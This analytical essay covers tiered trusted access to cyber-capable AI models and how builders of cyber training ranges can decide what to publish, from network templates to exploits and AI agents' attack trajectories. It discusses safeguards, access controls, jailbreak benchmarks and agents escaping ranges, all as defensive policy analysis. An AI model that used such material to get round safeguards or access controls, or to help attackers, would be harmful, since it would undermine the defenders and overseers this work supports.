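The February pilot combined automatic identity checks for individuals with an invitation-only route for researchers who needed a more permissive model. In April, OpenAI added tiers and said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* quotes Fouad Matin of OpenAI as saying that nobody should be "picking winners and losers when it comes to cybersecurity". OpenAI wants to avoid this by using objective criteria and automated checks. That should reduce favouritism, but OpenAI still chooses the criteria, and the most permissive models have gone to hand-picked customers first.

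OpenAI was not offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to US agencies when it announced the model. A week later it demonstrated the model to about 50 federal security staff. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones. OpenAI also gave the model to the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so they could test its abilities and safeguards.

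In August, OpenAI reorganised the tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue offers general models such as Sol without the outer screening, for work like reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red offers the specialised Cyber models for vulnerability research, testing exploits and authorised attacks. OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Blue.

GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reported that a select group of Red customers would get it first and that OpenAI planned to extend it to all Red customers over the following weeks. An OpenAI help page lists every Red organisation as eligible for GPT-5.6-Cyber but requires additional approval for GPT-6 Cyber, so Red effectively contains a further tier. The new model came with more account checks, and it contacts OpenAI more often when a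 user requests something high-risk. OpenAI also trained it on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident to make it stay within the systems a user has authorised, a measure aimed at accidents rather than misuse.

OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Cyber less than a month later. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2 Cyber，瞄准网络安全市场* (2026), a Chinese news report of 2 December, eligible customers can use it early through OpenAI's services or Amazon's cloud. OpenAI and Amazon are offering up to $25 million in cloud credits for security work in critical services. OpenAI gave no price or date for general availability. It also gave no test results, so it is hard to say how much more approved users can do with it than with GPT-6 Cyber.

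### Anthropic's narrower start

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it judged the model too dangerous to release widely and initially gave access to only about 40 organisations. Participants in this programme, Project Glasswing, include Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*). In May, Anthropic changed its rules to let participants warn others who might have the same vulnerabilities.

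There is a good case for starting with companies like these, because a flaw that Microsoft fixes is fixed for everyone who installs the update. But *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that when only a small circle can run a model, outsiders can't easily measure how many of its findings are false alarms or how good its fixes are. They have to rely on what the developer and its partners choose to publish.

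Anthropic's approach now looks much more like OpenAI's. Its Cyber Verification Program, which started in April, covered only the Opus and Sonnet models in July. It now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. Independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters can apply for the lowest tier, Defense Access. A higher tier, Red Team Access, covers authorised attacks. The safeguards on each model still depend on the tier, so an independent researcher with Defense Access can't use all of Mythos 5.2's capabilities. Even so, within eight months Anthropic went from giving access to about 40 organisations to accepting individual applicants.

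Shao reports that Google, too, now gives vetted defenders its leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, without the usual restrictions on security work, through its Fairwind programme.

### Whether range builders qualify

OpenAI's announcements of the scheme in February, April, May and August don't mention cyber ranges, but the April and May announcements name "security education" as something approved users can continue to support. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) lists authorised red teaming, penetration testing (attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses) and "controlled validation" as uses for the most permissive model. Shao adds that Daybreak Red supports simulating attacks. Anthropic's Red Team tier covers adversary emulation (imitating a known attacker's behaviour).

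A range builder should therefore be able to qualify, but the tier depends on the job. Describing Brackwater's network is ordinary technical work and needs no special access. Running the whole attack to prove that the exercise can be won is closer to red teaming. Judging by OpenAI's figures, Daybreak Blue would probably be of little help with that if the model had to develop the exploits itself.

More realistic exercises may need the higher tier too. In May, the safeguards on OpenAI's middle tier still blocked malicious work on stealth and persistence, which means keeping a foothold through interruptions such as restarts and password changes. The AEGIS scenarios at CIDeX included no persistence, unlike the human-written ones. An instructor who wants Brackwater's technician to practise finding a hidden program needs a model to write a harmless version of one. That exercise is legitimate, but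 it could look exactly like the work the safeguards are meant to block.

Companies that sell ranges face another restriction. OpenAI said on a June help page that customers could not extend trusted access to external users or to products they sell, so a vendor could not let its customers ask the permissive model for new scenarios. The vendor could perhaps use the model internally and sell the finished ranges, since the rule concerned access to the model, but OpenAI told organisations with customer-facing products to consult it before applying for trusted access. It is also unclear whether a lecturer's students would count as external users.

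The companies could resolve most of this uncertainty by stating plainly that approved users may build and validate isolated training ranges. This would be a small step, because they already permit attacks on live systems with the owner's consent, which are riskier.

### Differential access

In 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, named the idea behind these schemes "differential access". Under this approach, defenders get powerful security capabilities earlier than attackers do, or in a fuller form. The aim is to strengthen defenders as well as keep attackers out, so IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* asks governments to promote adoption among defenders while limiting access to the most dangerous capabilities.

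The framework has three degrees of restriction. If a capability is modest, the developer promotes wide use and may publish the model openly. If it is stronger, the developer manages access through tiers. The developer denies access by default only when a capability could, for example, give a small criminal group the power of a state. Even then, it should give a few defenders access. The restrictions won't stop a rival that steals a model or builds its own, and defenders who have never used such a model would be unprepared.

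The right degree of access also depends on the defender. The maker of an operating system can use a powerful model well, keep it secure, and pass on the benefit to millions of customers. Brackwater can do none of these, so it would be among the last to get access. IAPS proposes favouring defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers and security service providers.

One of its suggestions is that the operator of a very capable model, perhaps a government, keep the model to itself and carry out realistic test attacks for other organisations as a service. This would suit ranges particularly well. Brackwater could have a demanding exercise without anyone there using the model. It would have to trust the operator with a copy of its network, and somebody would have to pay, but solving those problems seems easier than teaching one technician to supervise an attack agent.

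Some critics think the existing schemes don't go far enough. In Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, the researchers who coined the term argue that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete plan for using access to improve defence at the organisations that need it most. In *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call both companies' programmes important but limited in scope, and want a federal programme to expand them.

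Others distrust the companies that control access. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* warns that these companies could limit access unfairly, and that strict policies can leave defenders without a model when they need one, as Hugging Face found. Woodward and Rogoyski think the rules on releasing models get too much attention compared with how organisations deploy and contain them. The 2026 test incidents support this view, because the people running those tests already had all the access they wanted.

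### What anyone can download

All of these schemes control only models that run on a company's own computers, not models that people can download. The published range generators work well with downloadable models, so someone whom both OpenAI and Anthropic turned away could still build hundreds of ranges. RangeFactory validated its 1,148 ranges with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and ScenarioForge performed as well with a small version of Qwen as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

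A stronger model would not have produced many more ranges either, since Kimi-K3's results on the rejected candidates implied only about 55 extra. The objection seems right about how many ranges people can generate, because limits on the strongest models will hardly affect that number.

Computing power may be an obstacle. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* says that most people have the hardware for only small open-weight models, which are usually weaker than the leading closed ones. At half a byte per parameter, a common compressed size, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than any office computer has. But the version of Qwen in the ScenarioForge test has 27 billion parameters, which would take about 14 gigabytes and fit on a good graphics card. Attackers who need a bigger model can rent a server. Hardware therefore does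 little to restrict range generation, though it makes the strongest attack agents less convenient to run.

A better reply is that the companies want to restrict attacks that only the best models can carry out, not range generation, and the gap between open and closed models on those attacks is still large. Woodward and Rogoyski report a joint UK and US assessment of Kimi K3 from July. One test used 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The most serious outcome was for a model to run code of its own choosing. Kimi K3 never did this, while the best closed models did it for about 20 of the flaws on average. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models finished it in six or seven.

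The same gap limits the ranges. RangeFactory discards any attack its agent can't complete, so a generator that uses an open-weight model will tend to produce exercises that such a model can complete. These are fine for beginners, but a bank that wants to practise against an attacker as good as GPT-6.2 Astra would need to test its range with a stronger model, and would have to apply for access to it.

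However, the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards for the assessment, which gave those models an advantage they don't have in public use. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For someone without approval, a weaker model that attempts an attack may be more useful than a stronger one that answers 1.5% of such requests.

If the NCSC is right, open-weight models should also catch up with today's best closed ones during 2027. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says most assessments suggest that China already has comparable models or will have them in slightly less than a year. Restricting access therefore offers only months of protection. OpenAI accepts this in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which calls the present a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen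 protections before advanced attack capabilities become widely available.

Whether the delay justifies its drawbacks depends on how defenders use it. GPT-6 Cyber offers some encouraging evidence. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to write working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. CyberScoop reports that the owners of the software received all the findings and fixed them. Brackwater benefits from those repairs if it installs the updates, even if nobody there has heard of Daybreak. But the updates don't fix the forgotten password on its web server, and the weaknesses attackers exploited in the autumn were of that ordinary kind.

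Some researchers would extend the limits to open-weight models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes three tiers of access based on what a system can do, whether or not its developer publishes the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests keeping most models open but allowing only verified researchers to download the few that exceed a safety threshold. Either proposal would formally close the loophole, but if one verified researcher shared the file or had it stolen, the model would become public permanently, and the developer could not cut off access by suspending an account. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that licence terms offer little practical security once the weights are out. It cites reports of military use of Meta's models, which their licence prohibited.

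The plan also needs cooperation from the developers who publish the strongest open-weight models, most of whom are Chinese. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption. Those controls failed because people could publish and copy the software at almost no cost.

For range building, trusted access therefore mostly affects people who follow the rules. A criminal who wants practice networks can use DeepSeek or Kimi without approval. A legitimate designer can also use those models for a basic exercise, but has to apply for trusted access to get help with a difficult one. That requirement is tolerable if approval is quick and fair, but otherwise hard to justify for this purpose.

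### Small companies, teachers and other countries

Price is becoming less of a barrier for small defenders. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits, a hundred times what the company committed to its security grants in February. Brackwater's technician can also apply without working for a famous company. But someone has to learn to use the model, supervise it and deal with what it finds, and the technician already has a full-time job.

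Attackers have fewer such problems. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that they can launch an attack from a laptop. Woodward and Rogoyski use the term "trailing-edge" for organisations with old systems and little money, which face better-equipped attackers but can't adopt the new defences. These organisations would probably benefit less from their own access to GPT-6 Cyber than from a security provider that has access and knows how to use it.

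Restricting access to the most capable models hurts advanced courses more than introductory ones. An introductory course needs believable networks with well-understood flaws, and a small open-weight model can help build those on a university's own computers. Advanced students should be learning to work with the tools that employers use, but if each student needs separate approval, a lecturer may have to demonstrate the model instead of letting students use it.

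People outside the United States are most at risk of losing access, because a government as well as a company can deny it to them. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (June 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute and the European Commission had obtained or been offered access to some of the restricted models, while most of the world had none.

Access can disappear quickly, as it did that same month. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department later exempted some trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos, and Fable returned internationally on 1 July with tighter safeguards. Woodward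 and Rogoyski note that the government had published no criteria for the decision and at first made no exception for allies.

A university abroad that had built its summer exercise around Fable would have lost the model for nearly three weeks through no fault of its own, probably with no right to compensation. A range generator that runs on a downloaded model can't lose access this way. China could stop its companies from publishing future models, as Woodward and Rogoyski warn, but copies already downloaded would continue to work. However, they would fall further behind the attackers that the exercises are supposed to imitate.

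## Weighing benefit against uplift when publishing range material

Whatever rules AI companies set for their strongest models, the builder of a finished range decides who gets a copy of its files. Suppose a university has built the Brackwater exercise and wants to put everything online. Other universities could teach with it right away, but criminals could also practise on it. The university can treat the files differently, because a network layout is much less useful to a criminal than the record of a successful attack.

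### Who gains from a publication

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a framework for deciding whether to publish. A publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have got it anyway. The same conditions apply to defenders, who also need a fix that works and a way to get it to everyone at risk.

Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because the software's maker can usually write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The paper warned building owners, but the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys.

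Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". AI agents have changed who is in this zone. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that in 2025 people found the harder capture-the-flag puzzles very difficult, even with a leading chatbot and eight hours. With today's agents, people without security expertise can solve all of them. More people can therefore use a published attack, but many of them have agents that could have worked it out without the publication. The biggest gains probably go to people with weaker agents, such as those that run on a home computer.

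Range builders can reply that most of their material is already public. Shevlane and Dafoe distrust this kind of argument because every researcher can use it to excuse one more small contribution. They want researchers to ask which rule the whole field should follow. This is a good objection when someone justifies publishing a new exploit by saying a rival is about to publish it. It is weaker for the old programs in Vulhub, because no rule can make them private again.

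### Why the two sides don't gain equally

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. He concluded that there is no single answer to which side AI will help.

Attackers need to break into only one company, but to do so they have to get past every defence there. If an intruder at Brackwater faces four defences and has an 80% chance of passing each one unnoticed, the whole attack has about a 41% chance of success. An intruder who tries five such companies has about a 93% chance of getting into at least one. A published exploit that made one of the four steps certain would raise the chance at Brackwater from 41% to 51%. That uplift is real, but much smaller than the exploit's perfect record in a range might suggest.

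Attackers can also adopt new tools faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that defenders in critical sectors need reliable tools but have no standard way to check the quality of AI tools, while attackers face no such constraint. This matters less for ranges than for software that protects a live network, because people lose only a few hours when a range breaks down.

The larger difference is who can act on what they learn. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* summarises a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe of what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. At low levels of investment, the increase helps attackers, because defenders have probably not found the flaws that attackers find. At high levels, it helps defenders, because a fixed system has a limited number of flaws and defenders can eventually repair them all.

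Mozilla, at the high end, fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*. Brackwater is at the low end, like many other businesses. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites UK government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 19% had given any staff security training in the past year. A free exercise could help with the training, but the companies that download it probably already train their staff.

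### When defenders do respond

A defender who acts on a warning may still fail to fix the problem. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents attacked and repaired software in five environments whose flaws had no published solutions. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. In a separate contest, the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code.

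The contest was harder on defenders than that figure shows, because the attacker could read every patch and also won if the repair broke the program. The 117 rounds continued the same sessions, so they are not independent trials. In further tests, after a defender had stopped the original exploit, another exploit worked in 92 of 524 checks (18%). Some of these checks were of unfinished repairs, but a defender who learns to block one published attack may still be open to a slightly different one, which is a reason to share varied exercises.

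*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites a more favourable result for defenders. Across 23 contests between agents, defenders patched 54.3% of the flaws while attackers gained entry through 28.3%. But the difference was not statistically significant when defenders had to keep the service running and prevent every intrusion. The defenders' apparent lead therefore depends heavily on how successful defence is defined, and a real company needs the stricter standard.

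*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats flaws as a queue, which each flaw joins when someone discovers it and leaves when someone patches or exploits it. In this model, AI can increase the number of successful attacks even if it speeds up attackers and defenders equally. Suppose people discover 100 flaws a month and attackers exploit five of them before a patch arrives. If discovery, attack and repair all become twice as fast, people discover 200 flaws a month and attackers exploit ten of them, which is the same share but twice as many break-ins.

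The study also found that patching times are heavy-tailed, meaning some flaws stay open far longer than the average, so the average is a poor guide to when an exploit is safe to publish. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) presents a related model in which security depends on the relative speeds of attack, discovery and patching, so speeding up only one of them may not be enough.

Forecasts of whether AI will help attackers or defenders more differ partly because they cover different periods. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, judged that AI had so far helped defenders more, but warned that this might not last. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* and *Frontier AI’s Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) both expect attackers to gain more in the short term, but allow that defenders could later catch up or pull ahead. CSIS is more hopeful and thinks AI can transform US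 defences if organisations coordinate and act quickly. Aspen Digital's *beyond model restrictions* describes the present, in which AI has sped up the discovery of flaws but repairs lag behind.

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes such shifts as both significant and difficult to measure. Even with a precise forecast, the university would have to decide what to do with each file by asking what defenders would lose without it and what attackers would gain from it.

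### A network template with no flaws

A template for Brackwater would show a web server, an office, a database and the rules for which machines can connect. If the university withholds it, other teachers have to design their own, and researchers can't compare their agents on the same network. These losses are modest, but publishing the template would give attackers almost nothing. RangeFactory's five templates came from public reference designs, so an attacker could already look up similar layouts.

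Skandylas and Asplund went further and openly released their generator, the software for running its scenarios and their 100,000 sample networks. Their system also specifies flaws, but anyone attacking the virtual machines has to supply a working exploit for each one. Publishing is the right choice for material like this, provided nobody copied the layout from a real company.

### A range of publicly known vulnerable software

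Withholding this kind of range hurts teachers most. If only a template is published, students have nothing to break into, and each university has to find suitable programs and make them work together. Attackers gain little from the older programs because they can already download them along with instructions.

If a range includes recent flaws, its builder can wait a few months to publish it while people install the patches. The delay hardly affects an introductory course, and evaluators can use the new range privately in the meantime.

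Publication can also harm the people who download the range. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* describes a study by Rani and Rossow of 509 sets of research files from leading security conferences. Many contained insecure code, and Rani and Rossow judged that 41.6% of the prevalent problems could matter in practice. The review recommends documenting how such software uses the network and removing passwords, keys and permissive settings before release. A range builder can't remove the flaws the exercise depends on, so clear instructions for isolating the range are essential.

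### A copy of a named organisation's network

If Brackwater were a real company, a faithful copy of its network would be dangerous to publish even if it contained no exploits. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who contrasts open-source software with land mines. Programmers publish their code partly because outsiders find and fix its flaws. An army keeps the locations of its mines secret because outsiders have little to teach it and the enemy would learn a lot.

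Publishing a copy of a company's real network would help attackers more than it would help other defenders. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, a former head of the US National Security Agency's hacking team, who said his team took the time to know a target network better than the people who designed it. A published copy would save an attacker much of that time. If the company kept the copy private, its own staff could still train on it, and other defenders would lose very little because they could learn the same things from a fictional company with a similar layout.

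Changing the names and addresses in a copy of a real network may not hide which company it belongs to, since an unusual combination of products can identify the company. The copy therefore deserves more protection than a tested exploit for a ten-year-old flaw, although the exploit looks more dangerous. Building a new network that teaches the same lesson is safer.

### A checked attack procedure

Without the attack procedure, an instructor can't easily confirm that the exercise still works or help a class that gets stuck, and other researchers can't repeat the attack. The procedure also saves an attacker some trial and error, which matters most while many machines are still unpatched.

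For defensive training, the university could publish the logs an attack leaves behind and keep the attack steps private. Brackwater's technician needs to recognise the signs of an intrusion and can learn them from the logs. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest giving releases a "defensive bias" by putting extra effort into material that mainly helps defenders. Someone has to check the logs before the university publishes them, because recorded network traffic can contain the exploit.

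Defensive material can also help attackers directly. In one round that Heldt and colleagues examined closely, the defender's patch stopped the original exploit. The attacker then read the patch, and an attack succeeded in a later test. A range that includes the repaired version of a program may therefore need the same review as one that includes the exploit.

### A collection of attack trajectories

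Researchers lose the most if a builder withholds trajectories. They need the records to see where an agent went wrong, to check whether the verifier scored the attempt correctly, and to study what an AI attacker looks like to a defender. An attacker could use the same records to train an agent, though nobody has measured how much Jiang and colleagues' 5,541 trajectories would help.

Patching, the usual remedy for a published flaw, can't remove a skill that an agent has learned. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* similarly argues that someone who finds one flaw can warn the software's maker and wait for a fix, but the builder of a general-purpose attack agent has no particular maker to warn. Trajectories do lose value as free models catch up, so a collection from GPT-6.2 Astra's runs against Zero Energy would stay sensitive for longer than one from Kimi-K3.

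In the meantime, a builder can publish a summary of each run that lists when the agent reached each machine, where it stopped and how long it took, without the commands. This would support most statistical work and give an attacker very little to train on, but it would not show whether the agent had found a shortcut.

### What ScenarioForge and RangeFactory release

Acosta and colleagues released their work very openly, in four repositories that hold the ScenarioForge software, its catalogues, the testing program and the data. The data include all 226 fixed scenarios and the models' answers and scores from the comparison on 50 requests. Each scenario comes with its full specification, the random seed, evidence from the run and a reproduction bundle.

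The bundle is a compressed file that contains the scenario, a list for checking that its files are unchanged, and the sources of the material generated for the exercise. Anyone who imports it can rebuild the same exercise without a language model. Acosta and colleagues include a bundle with every scenario in the public dataset, though they warn that bundles need protection.

This is less contradictory than it sounds, because the passwords in the public bundles belong to imaginary accounts and the researchers removed the credentials for their own systems and AI providers. A leaked flag therefore mainly harms the exercise, since a student can look up the answer. An instructor can reduce that problem by generating a variant from the same specification with a new seed. The warning matters much more to a company that uses ScenarioForge to model its own network, because its bundle might contain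 real secrets.

Jiang and colleagues divide RangeFactory's material by role. The environment descriptions and evaluation data leave out the verifier's secrets. The exploit files, attack guides and raw trajectories need a security review, after which the researchers may redact or withhold them. Any they share will be under a controlled, research-only policy. They don't explain who will do the review or what would make a file fail it.

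Two other projects made choices between these. *MobileCybench* (2026) tests whether agents can find flaws in mobile apps, and its developers found 23 unreported flaws while building and running it. Heldt and colleagues also worked with unpatched flaws, so they had more reason for secrecy.

| Project | Released | Held back or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| ScenarioForge | Software, catalogues, 226 scenarios with reproduction bundles, and evidence from the runs | Credentials for the researchers' systems and AI providers |
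| RangeFactory | Environment descriptions and evaluation data | Exploit files, attack guides and raw trajectories, subject to review |
| MobileCybench | Testing software, 13 app environments, 495 automatic checks, and five flaws that were already public | Agents' exploits and run logs, and the remaining flaws until fixes ship |
| Heldt and colleagues | Anonymous results and analysis scripts | Private code, exploit instructions, patches and agents' logs |

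Both publication policies are reasonable for most of what they cover, and it would be unfair on this evidence to call ScenarioForge careless and RangeFactory responsible. ScenarioForge's scenarios include hints and solution notes, but its automatic checks never exploit the vulnerable programs, so Acosta and colleagues had no collection of tested attacks to withhold. RangeFactory routinely produces such a collection, though its policy could be more open about old flaws whose exploits anyone can download.

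### What withholding costs science

Jiang and colleagues say that their published methods and counting rules are enough to support their overall results. Readers can check that 1,148 is 62.4% of 1,840, but without the attack records they can't check whether the verifier accepted an attack that had failed. Heldt and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own work. Readers can recalculate their tables from the anonymous results but can't repeat the experiments from the public files.

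*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) identifies subtle defects that produced believable numbers in an earlier test of agents' defences. Recalculating a table would not expose such defects, because they are in the data rather than the arithmetic.

Researchers can also withhold material out of ordinary reluctance to share, not for security. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a survey of research on attack agents, found that 50% of papers did not release their prototypes, but only 7% explicitly described this as a security measure. The others may have had good reasons, but readers can't tell. The open-science rules reproduced in *ExploitBench* (2026) address this by requiring authors to list everything needed to evaluate their work and justify each item they can't share, and by encouraging them to offer a partial, synthetic or redacted version instead. Range builders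 could adopt the same rules with little extra work.

Publishing everything can also make evaluations less reliable. Heldt and colleagues point out that once tasks and solutions are public, future models may learn them in training or look them up, so a high score may show only that a model had access to the answer. An evaluator could therefore have good reason to withhold an attack guide even if attackers would have no use for it.

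### Staged release and vetted reviewers

A builder can release the safer files immediately and the riskier ones later. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students then built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. A delay is useful only if attackers can't easily make the same thing, or if defenders use the extra time.

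A delay in publishing should end when the risk has fallen. *MobileCybench* adds each flaw when its fix ships, so the delay gives users a chance to protect themselves. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* withholds its full attack collections until the final version of the paper is public. This is easier to schedule, but publishing a paper doesn't make anyone safer. For exploits, a better rule would be to wait until some months after a patch is released, so people have time to install it. For trajectories, the builder could wait until a freely available model performs as well as the one that made them.

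Reviewers can check the restricted files in the meantime. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, recommends keeping the exact attacks private but storing them securely with the test settings, outputs and scores. Authorised auditors can examine this evidence, so readers don't have to rely on the developer's word. A reviewer of RangeFactory could replay a random sample of the 1,148 attacks and publish how many worked without publishing the attacks themselves.

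Heldt and colleagues make a broader offer, inviting researchers to request controlled access to their environments and promising to help them reproduce the full study, subject to safeguards and disclosure of the flaws. However, someone has to decide who qualifies. As with verified access to models, a well-known laboratory will probably get access more easily than a student at a small university, and one careless reviewer could leak everything.

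### Ranges that people can enter but not copy

A hosted range runs on its owner's computers, and users connect to it over a network. ScenarioForge already provides the technical basis for this by letting participants attach their own machines to a running exercise. The university could let another class attack Brackwater for an afternoon without handing over the scenario files, the flags or the solution. Outside researchers could test their own agents on the same network and see whether they got similar results.

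Hosting a range protects the attack guides, the verifier and any part of the network that the user hasn't broken into. A user who takes full control of a machine inside the range can still copy the software on it, but this matters little if the software is already public. Users can also record everything their own agents do, so hosting can't prevent them from collecting new trajectories. The owner can limit the number of attempts and close the account of someone who seems to be collecting training data.

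The owner of a hosted range also has to pay for the computers, keep users apart and stop agents from escaping onto the internet. A range of old public flaws has too little to protect to justify that work, so offering it as a download is better. Hosting makes more sense for a difficult range with recent flaws, where evaluators need the answers to stay secret. It could also suit a copy of a real company's network if the only users are people the company would trust with the original.
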